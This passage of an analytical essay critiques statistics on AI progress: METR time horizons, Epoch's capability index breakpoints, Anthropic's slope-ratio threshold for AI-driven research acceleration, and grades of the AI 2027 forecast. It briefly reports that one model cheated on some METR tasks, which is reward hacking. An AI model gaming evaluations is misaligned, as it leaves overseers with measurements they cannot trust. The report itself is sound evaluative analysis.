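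Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two sigmoids. One represents the basic ability of AI models and has its inflection point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning, which began with o1, and has its inflection point in June 2026. When one levels off, growth in the other can keep the total rising almost exponentially. Once both have levelled off, the total plateaus unless there is another breakthrough of the same kind.

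This version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's newest usable horizon dates from May. By then, horizons were well above an exponential with a seven-month doubling time, so the two-part model's forecast was probably too low even before its predicted plateau. Horizons could still plateau at a higher level. Ge and colleagues present their models as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and accept that exponential growth may continue.

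METR objects to fitting sigmoids while growth shows no sign of slowing. The early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. The failed ceiling of under five hours is an example. The same objection applies to confident claims that there is no ceiling, since Moss's saturating curve fitted the record as well as the other curves did.

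### What a doubling means on different parts of the scale

Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship bend and estimated it from 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly changed between about two minutes and about 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

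Their version predicted results on held-out task families better than METR's did by every measure they tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The new horizons for some of these models were outside METR's 95% intervals. These models are at the start of the windows from 2023 and 2024, where an error has a large effect on the slope.

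Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results counts against the idea that the recent speed-up is only an effect of the flat stretch. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, including any change in its rate of growth, even if the minutes and hours on its axis are less accurate for models from 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the chart.

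### Measurements after May 2026

The last model METR added to its Time Horizon 1.1 chart was the early Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026. In the same update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR had already called the task suite nearly saturated.

In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The lowest would put the model below Claude Mythos Preview, which could suggest that growth had stalled, while the highest would suggest an extraordinary acceleration. The scoring rule can move the end of the trend far more than any of the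 choices of starting date.

METR published an update with a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

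That is evidence against a general plateau by mid-2026, but only for work that a computer can check. When AI models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The new tasks also make comparisons with earlier forecasts harder. In January, replacing or revising part of the suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and METR had retested fewer than half of its models. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising steadily with human time beyond the current 30-hour limit. Horizons could rise sharply with only a small gain in ability if difficulty flattens again, or appear to stall if it steepens. A fair test of the 2025 forecast on the new suite would need new horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, so that the baseline and the latest value come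 from the same tasks.

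## The search for the date when Epoch's capability index sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That date came from a computer search through thousands of possible dates. It falls five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the o1 series, which are the usual explanation for the speed-up.

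### How the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one long record, using 1,324 results from 179 models. Each model had taken at least four of the benchmarks, and the overlaps show which benchmarks are harder. Their formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

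score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. A computer picks the values of C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones.

A model's score can therefore change even if nobody tests it again. Suppose a model gets half the questions right on a new benchmark whose estimated difficulty is 1.6. Based on that result alone, the model's estimated capability is also 1.6. If results from later models lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty to 1.5, the older model's estimated capability falls to 1.5 too. In practice, the model's results on other benchmarks make the change smaller. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because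 few models have done well on them yet.

The units are arbitrary, since adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI scales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one unit in the paper worth about 24 points. Those two models came out 413 days apart, so by definition the index rises 17.7 points a year between them in every edition. A rate in points per year is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rate in another period.

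Refits usually move the top scores by a point or two. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7.

### The two-piece fit and its false alarms

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the models that set records, one up to a breakpoint and one after it. They estimated the breakpoint as part of the same fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one, was above a threshold.

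They first tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. When progress doubled in speed for all models and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a twofold one.

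In artificial data with steady progress, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that progress had sped up by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study.

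On the real data, the break came in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, which is just under the chosen threshold of 2.

This near miss is very weak evidence for or against a speed-up. The later slope would have passed at 0.704, a difference of less than half an ECI point a year, while the scores of individual models are uncertain by two or three points or more. The threshold also tests for a doubling, so a smaller speed-up would fail it. But a ratio of 2.05 wouldn't have established a speed-up either. Because the fit chose the date, the 1.95 has to be compared with the ratios that the same search finds in data with a steady trend, as in the sup-F test, and the false-alarm rates suggest that large ratios are common there.

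### Epoch's rerun of the search

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies a similar search to the index itself, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025. It fitted two trend lines that meet at a break, and tried 5,000 dates for that break. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. The ratio is 1.85, which Epoch rounds up to a 90% acceleration. Resampling the data gave 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

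Epoch compared the two-piece fit with a single line using AIC and BIC, two measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra coefficients. Lower is better on both. The two-piece fit scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the single line. An ordinary F test, which can be calculated from the AIC values, gives a p-value of about 0.007 if April 2024 had been chosen in advance, and about 0.03 if the date is treated as one more coefficient. The true p-value is probably higher, because both figures assume independent errors and searching for a break date gives the fit more freedom than adding an ordinary coefficient does. A bootstrap like the one Jaffe and Sherburn ran for TasteVal would give a better estimate.

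The size of the speed-up depends heavily on where the earlier period starts. The table uses Epoch's scores to compare the average yearly rise before and after GPT-4 Turbo, released on 9 April 2024. From then to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the rise was 16.6 points a year.

| Start of the earlier period | Points a year up to April 2024 | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
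| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 12.3 |

Epoch notes that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't change its conclusions much. That is true of its conclusion that progress sped up, but the "90%" figure depends on a few old models with very uncertain scores. For example, the 90% interval for the score of Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the early record-setters, runs from 94 to 127. GPT-4's high score also makes the following year look flat, which can happen when a record is partly due to luck.

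The result also depends on a single recent model. Epoch's table for this analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with 132.3 points and a date of 24 May 2024. The September 2026 table splits it into a May version with 127.2 points and a September version with 132.7. The jump to 132 therefore probably belongs in September, after the first reasoning models had already scored higher. Without it, the next record in Epoch's table is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points in June. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repeating the search moves the break to May and raises the ratio from 1.85 to 1.98.

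### From 15 points a year to 14

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The earlier figure of 15.5 covers a different period, so the drop to 14 does not by itself show a slowdown. The earlier line starts in April 2024 and includes the rise to the first reasoning models, where the newer line begins. A line through only the reasoning models in Epoch's earlier table, which ended in 2025, rises by 13.5 points a year, so the 2026 releases if anything raised the rate.

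Epoch compares the 14 points a year with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The line for models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it overlaps with the other line by more than five months. Epoch is comparing two kinds of model here, so this claim differs from the one about progress before and after a date.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 167 according to Epoch's page on the model. That is 17 points above GPT-5 in just under 13 months, or 15.8 a year. An error of three points in Astra's score would move the rate to 13.0 or 18.6, so this comparison can't distinguish a rate of 14 from one of 15.5. The rate also depends on the starting model. It is 14.2 from o1, 17.6 from Gemini 3 Pro and 19.2 from Claude Fable 5, which came out only three months before Astra. All of these are well above the 8.3 that Epoch found before April 2024, so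 the faster pace had lasted for two years.

Astra also fits the September trend, which used data from before its release. The trend value for the release day was 165.3, and the 90% range for the next record-setter was 162.0 to 170.8.

### A step or a steeper slope

The first reasoning models may have caused a one-time jump in the ECI, a period of faster progress, or both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, used it to predict the next six months of scores, and repeated the test as the early part grew. On three measures, including the ECI, separate lines for models with and without reasoning predicted the scores best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the test couldn't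 establish the exact shape of the trend.

A step would also explain why the search put the break in April. In the September 2026 figures, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The two lines cross in early February if extended backwards. A fit whose lines must join can reach the higher level in September only by turning upwards months earlier. One would therefore expect an April break from a step in September followed by faster growth, even if nothing happened in April. The dispute over warming after 1998 depended on the same choice between joined and separate lines.

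Fitting each reading to Epoch's 17 scores from before 2026 shows what that reading would have predicted. In the two fits with a step, the step is on 12 September 2024.

| Fit | AIC | Latest slope, points a year | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 10.9 | 156.9 | 159.5 |
| Step, same slope before and after | 44.2 | 8.8 | 156.0 | 158.1 |
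| Joined lines, break in April 2024 | 43.6 | 15.5 | 162.9 | 166.6 |
| Step and a new slope | 43.0 | 13.5 | 161.1 | 164.3 |
| Observed | | | 162.5 | 167 |

At the end of 2025, a step with no lasting change in speed fitted almost as well as Epoch's acceleration. AIC makes the step look slightly better than it should, because it includes no penalty for choosing the date with hindsight. The 2026 scores count strongly against the step. Its prediction for Astra is nine points too low, compared with 7.5 points for the single line.

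A single miss like this wouldn't be decisive, since GPT-3.5 is 7.8 points from the single line even though the line was fitted to data that includes it. But the four models that set records earlier in 2026 were also above both lines, and the gap from the single line grew from 3.0 points in February to 7.5 in September. Refits can't explain that, because they moved the leading scores of late 2025 by only about a point.

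The last two fits in the table are much harder to tell apart. They differ by only 2.3 points for Astra, less than the uncertainty in its score. Newer releases will show whether the faster slope continues, but they will provide little evidence about a step in 2024. Someone would need to test more of the 2024 models on more benchmarks to make their scores precise enough to show whether the index jumped in September or had been climbing faster since spring. Epoch AI also points out that a real acceleration may be gradual, with no single date when it began.

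### Which benchmarks went into the index

The speed-up could also be real but narrower than a "general capability" index suggests. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Companies can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, so these subjects suit reinforcement learning, which they used to train reasoning models. If models improved faster in these subjects and at the old rate elsewhere, an index with many mathematics and programming benchmarks would still accelerate.

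The weighting depends partly on how people happen to group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues use one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions or answers. Giving each model a single score also hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

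Two of the other measures in Epoch's 2026 report, METR's time horizons and an index built from mathematics benchmarks, also showed an acceleration, but they cover much the same skills as the ECI. The details still differ between measures. Epoch's earlier search put the acceleration in METR's data at 40%, starting in October 2024. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained models for such conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

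This is the least tested of the rival interpretations. The most direct check would be to recalculate the index without mathematics and programming, but that would require benchmarks from other fields that can measure models from both 2023 and 2026, and Epoch says few benchmarks cover such a wide range. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and programming, but it scales them to the same level as the general index, so their levels can't show which field moved faster.

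It is easier to test whether the faster slope lasts. If the index rises by 14 points a year from Astra's 167, it would reach about 181 in September 2027. At the older rate of about 6 points a year, it would reach about 173. At the start of 2027 the two paths are less than three points apart, which is too close to tell them apart from one model's score.

By 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places in the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch's September trend gives 168 for that date, with a range of 165 to 174. But on 4 November Epoch changed the calculation to a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability. A fair test of the September trend needs old and new models scored with the same version of the index.

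## Anthropic's slope ratio at three breakpoints

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a slope ratio to help make a safety decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up development of the next.

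Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated 7 April, explains why the company measures overall progress. If progress hasn't accelerated, AI is unlikely to be accelerating it. Any acceleration could come from AI, more staff, better tools or more computing power, so Anthropic has to investigate further when it finds one. The company needed a new test because Mythos Preview had passed the top human thresholds on nearly all the automated research tasks Anthropic had previously relied on.

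Steady progress doesn't completely rule out a contribution from AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old speed, AI could have doubled the pace and left the trend unchanged.

### Two months or four

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few results link the two sets, so scores on the two indices aren't comparable. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists that model at 157 on the public index, while its AECI score is about 154.

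For the trend, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model, keeps only the models that set a new company record, and makes a two-piece fit like Epoch's. Instead of searching for the best break date, it tried the three releases before Mythos Preview and reported the range of ratios, 1.86 to 4.3. The slopes, in points a year, are known for both ends of that range:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
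|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The policy gives a doubling as its example of dramatic acceleration, and the slope ratio is above or below two depending on the breakpoint. The slopes before the break are almost the same, so the difference comes from the slope after it. With a break at Opus 4.5, the later line covers 134 days and three models. With a break at Opus 4.6, it covers 61 days and two models, and a line fits any two scores exactly, whatever their errors. If Mythos Preview's score is three points too high, an ordinary fit to the later models is too steep by about 8 points a year in the longer window and 18 in the shorter one.

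A later breakpoint also exaggerates a one-time jump. Suppose the old trend rises by s points a year and a new model lands e points above it, t years after the breakpoint. A line from the old trend at the breakpoint to the new model has a slope of s + e/t, so

slope ratio = 1 + e/(s·t).

A jump of fixed size raises the slope ratio more when the comparison window is shorter. Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic put the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line. Those figures give a ratio of 3.6 after 61 days. If later models keep the same 5.8-point lead over the old line, the ratio falls to 1.9 after six months and 1.4 after a year, even though the underlying rate of progress never changed.

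The ratio also depends on which date is used for the newest model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but had been using an early version internally since 24 February, only 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6. Plotting it at the earlier date would raise the ratio from 3.6 to about 11. The comparison would be unfair unless Anthropic also plotted the older models at the dates when its staff first used them, but the size of the change shows that a slope measured over a few weeks is weak evidence.

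### What the company's checks can show

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to test whether the bend depended on any of them, and found the ratio relatively stable. But it concludes in the same card that the size of the bend varies significantly with changes to the data and method. Together, these statements support an upward bend but not a particular ratio.

Removing benchmarks can reveal that a result depends on a few unusual tests, but it can't correct a bias that all the remaining tests share. Anthropic considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could favour or penalise Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so few could measure it precisely.

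Anthropic used a walk-forward check to test whether every new model had looked like a break when it first appeared. It refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then. This is fairer than comparing Mythos Preview's new score with older scores that later benchmarks have helped to correct. It also matches how Anthropic uses the ratio, where the last point is always the newest model, whose score is the least certain.

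The bend at Mythos Preview would mean little if earlier models had often looked like breaks and then fallen back to the trend. Anthropic describes the purpose of checking for this but gives no figures. There are also too few models to show that Mythos Preview's departure was statistically unusual. Eight record-setters came before it, and if the first three are needed to establish a line, five remain for comparison. Even with steady progress, any given model of the six has a one-in-six chance of showing the largest departure. The check also can't identify the cause of a break or show whether a faster trend will last.

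The published error bars are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks. If a score behaved like an average of independent benchmark results, the interval would be about half as wide as it should be, unless Anthropic rescaled it. An index score isn't a simple average, so the factor of two is only a rough guide.

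### Four reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic accepts that its capability trend bent upwards but gives four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it gave some external reviewers more information.

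The company also points out that the slope covers the period when it was building Mythos Preview. If AI had caused the bend, earlier models would be responsible, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. That is a good reason not to judge Mythos Preview by this slope, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI in the bend. It also means the ratio can detect a feedback loop only after at least one generation of models has contributed to it.

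Another argument is that making staff more productive doesn't speed up research progress by the same amount. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, based on the geometric mean of their answers. Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two. It thinks doubling the pace of progress would require about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what staff reported.

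The relationship between productivity and progress is disputed. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold speed-up in the work would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that the same gain would make it only 1.3 times as fast. On the same assumption, Greenblatt's estimate implies that doubling the pace of progress would take a 5.6-fold productivity gain, not far above the fourfold gain staff reported. The fourfold figure is uncertain because it comes from an informal, opt-in poll on the company's internal Slack, with 130 responses. Anthropic warns against relying on people's quick reactions to such a question.

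Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it concentrated on positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

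Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that daily use of the model suggested it was far from replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The slope ratio didn't make that judgement easier, because it showed an acceleration the first time Anthropic published it.

### Faster trend or larger model

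Some outside readers thought the bend might be the start of a faster trend. They estimated from Anthropic's chart that scores had risen about eight points over Opus 4.6 in two months, a gain that would have taken six months at the old rate. Anthropic didn't publish the scores as a table, so abstatisticalconsulting had to extract them from the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

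One way to test the faster trend is to convert it into METR's time horizons. Suppose horizons had been doubling every three months and growth then sped up by a factor of 4.3. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, Mythos Preview would have reached about 87 hours two months later, compared with 19 hours without the speed-up. METR's imprecise estimate of 17.4 hours for an early version does not support a fourfold acceleration, since even the top of its interval is well below 87 hours.

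Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and acknowledged that it was less capable than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On the company's index, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line fitted through Opus 4.6, which is within the usual scatter, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger.

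If he is right, the jump was a step, like the one the first reasoning models may have caused in Epoch's index. But we can't tell from Opus 4.7 whether Mythos Preview sped up later research, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only nine days before Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it didn't set a company record. Leaving out weaker models makes sense when the question is how fast the best one improves, but it means the ratio can't fall until a model sets a new record. The ratio stayed at 1.86 to 4.3 through the release of Opus 4.8 in May. Anthropic scored that model at 155.5 using only 11 evaluations, down from 25 in previous launches. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on the same 11.

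### Mythos 5 and Opus 5

Claude Mythos 5 set a new record on 9 June with a score of 161.3, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos Preview's score was 158.9 after a refit of the index.

The June card states that Mythos 5 is included in the slope-ratio analysis, but its discussion gives no new ratio. The main evidence is now how far the models are from the line fitted before Mythos Preview. Both Mythos models were above that line by a similar amount, which Anthropic interpreted as a one-time upward shift of the old trend. It therefore describes Mythos 5 both as above the historical trend and as on trend. These descriptions are compatible because the first refers to the original line and the second to the shifted one.

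Distance from the old line distinguishes a step from a lasting acceleration better than the slope ratio does, because the distance stays the same after a step but keeps growing after a change in slope. The slope ratio would stay above 1 for a long time in both cases. Anthropic argued that compounding gains from AI would have pushed Mythos 5 further from the line, and that the model's score was inconsistent with such acceleration.

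That conclusion was too strong to draw from one new model after only 63 days. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 158.9 points on 7 April and compares the old rate of 13.6 points a year with twice that rate. It includes Claude Opus 5, whose score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (July 2026).

| Model and date | Expected at old rate | Expected at double rate | Observed | 95% interval |
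|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | 161.3 | 163.6 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 162.9 | 167.0 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |

Both observations are closer to the old rate, and the July score is nearly low enough to rule out a doubling. But both intervals include both forecasts, even before allowing for error in the starting score. Mythos 5 was also an early test for any feedback from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had first used widely less than four months earlier.

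METR provided some independent evidence in June. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR also relied on a small amount of information from Anthropic, so its check of the trend was not fully independent.

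Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line, and it scored at least as high as Mythos 5. If it is smaller than the Mythos models, model size alone can't explain why it reached their level. On the published scores, the Opus series had gained 6.6 points since Opus 4.8 in May, a rate of at least 28 points a year, so someone tracking only Opus models would have seen no bend in April and a sharp one in July. The exact rate is unreliable because the two scores come from different sets of benchmarks, 11 for Opus 4.8 and 40 for Opus 5.

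Anthropic classed Opus 5 as a non-frontier model because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5, although its score was nominally the highest so far. The ratio therefore stayed the same again. In June, Anthropic had counted Mythos 5 as a new record even though its interval also overlapped with its predecessor's. This inconsistency probably didn't help Anthropic's case, since Opus 5 was only about five points above the old line and including it would have lowered the ratio. But changing the rule between models makes the ratio harder to interpret.

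### What counts as "sustained"

In April, Anthropic concluded that the bend didn't reflect a doubling caused by AI. By May, it was describing that conclusion as finding no "sustained" doubling caused by AI. The word "sustained" doesn't appear in April's discussion of the trend or in the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic repeated this standard in June and July. Its internal measures, which it publishes only in part, showed a meaningful speed-up from AI, mostly in engineering work. In June it described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling, and in July as "short of" one. It also called the evidence from the index inconclusive, didn't interpret Opus 5 as a further change in slope, and said it would keep monitoring new models.

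In practice, "sustained" has come to mean that successive models must move further from the old trend. This requirement is reasonable because a single strong model can produce a ratio of 4.3 without any lasting change in pace. But Anthropic also says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. Waiting for several more models reduces the risk of a false alarm but makes it more likely that the warning will come too late.

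None of these cards defines how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained. If the slope of 13.6 points a year doubled, scores would rise about 3.4 points further above the old line every three months. The published intervals extend roughly four points either side of a score, so one new model's score after three months couldn't settle the question. Six months might also be too short if the intervals are really twice as wide. Before it tests the next model, Anthropic could remove much of the ambiguity by specifying the baseline, the length of the comparison window and the distance from the baseline that would count as a sustained doubling.

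## AI 2027 graded at different dates

Dates and numbers published in advance leave less room for choice than Anthropic's undefined "sustained" doubling. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since graded it several times. Its estimates of actual progress range from 58% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and in November 2026 it found one measure running five months ahead of the scenario.

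Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. Their most likely year for artificial general intelligence was 2027, but their medians were somewhat later, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't contradict what they believed. In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best programmers in March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. Steady progress that reached it in 2030 would be about 0.4 times as fast as the scenario.

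### From one prediction to a new timeline

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks whether events are roughly following a concrete scenario written earlier. If they are, it calculates a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction, averages the multipliers, and stretches the timeline for the rest of the scenario to match.

AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. Counting from the scenario's release to the middle of each month, the predicted rise was 73 days and the actual rise was 195, so the multiplier (predicted time divided by actual time) is 0.37. Lifland later gave the figure as 0.44. Both figures fit the published months, since the multiplier can range from 0.28 to 0.49 depending on the days chosen.

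The date of grading matters more. A private company's official valuation changes only when investors agree a new price. When the first grading came out on 12 February 2026, OpenAI's was still $500 billion. AI 2027 had predicted that value 73 days after publication, and 315 days had passed, so a multiplier based on that day's valuation would have been 0.23. According to Reuters, OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in March. The scenario's valuation reaches $1 trillion in April 2026, and if it grows at a steady percentage from June 2025, it passes $852 billion after about 307 days. By the end of March, 362 days had passed, which gives a multiplier of 0.85, so one funding round would have changed the verdict from less than a quarter of the predicted pace to nearly on schedule.

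### The February 2026 grades

The AI Futures Project concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averages over categories of predictions ranged from 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The difference comes largely from computing power, which was mostly on pace and is the subject of seven of the 15 individual predictions. If those seven averaged 0.9, the other eight must have averaged 0.62, since the overall mean was 0.75. The group preferred to weight categories because the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power can achieve, which other predictions measure directly. This choice is reasonable, and the seven predictions about computing power are hardly independent tests, but nobody had fixed the weights when the scenario came out.

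AI 2027 forecast that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. If the forecast rises in a straight line until the end of August, that score means progress was 0.19 times as fast as forecast. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, and the same calculation gives 0.38.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation grew more slowly than predicted. The average for the financial category was 0.80.

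The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depended on which line counted as the forecast. The multiplier was 0.66 against the line on the group's April 2025 graph, which contained an error. It was 1.04 against a central run of the underlying model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

People who relied on the published graph got a forecast that was too fast, and the grade for that graph still reflects this after the correction. The grade for the corrected line better shows whether the group's model described progress well. The group also said its newer model would have produced a grade between the two.

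The ambiguity is worse by the end of 2026. The old model's central run then reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. A run of the newer model, adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed, reaches about a year, roughly 17 times as long for the same scenario. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are too short to test either value.

### A starting value revised downward

The lowest grade, a multiplier of about 0.17, was for research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. The grade was low mainly because the estimated starting value had changed, so it does not mean that uplift grew at only a sixth of the predicted speed.

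After the scenario came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project explained under its February grading that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as that original estimate. The group had made it look as if there had been almost no progress by comparing a revised figure with an unrevised one.

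In an invented example, a forecast has uplift starting at 1.15 and rising by 0.02 a month. Better evidence later shows that uplift actually started at 1.03, and after ten months it is 1.18. The forecast reached 1.18 after a month and a half, so the multiplier is 1.5/10, or 0.15. But actual uplift rose by 0.15 over the ten months, compared with a forecast rise of 0.20, so its slope was 75% of the predicted one.

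The group therefore said its grade was arguably too harsh. The low level still matters, because an AI that helps researchers less than expected will take longer to reach the point where it can replace them. A lag describes this shortfall better than a multiplier. In a later model, the group assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially, with a doubling time that Kokotajlo put at five months. If the true starting value of that quantity was half the original estimate, every later level arrives five months late, even if growth is as fast as predicted.

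Better data on uplift would improve the grading more than a better formula would. A survey of Anthropic's technical staff found a median twofold coding speed-up, while the METR trial found a slowdown. The two studies covered different people and tools, and neither measured AI research as a whole. Because the graders had to estimate both the starting and latest values for uplift, their grade for it is much less reliable than their grade for revenue.

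### Why the grade rose by August

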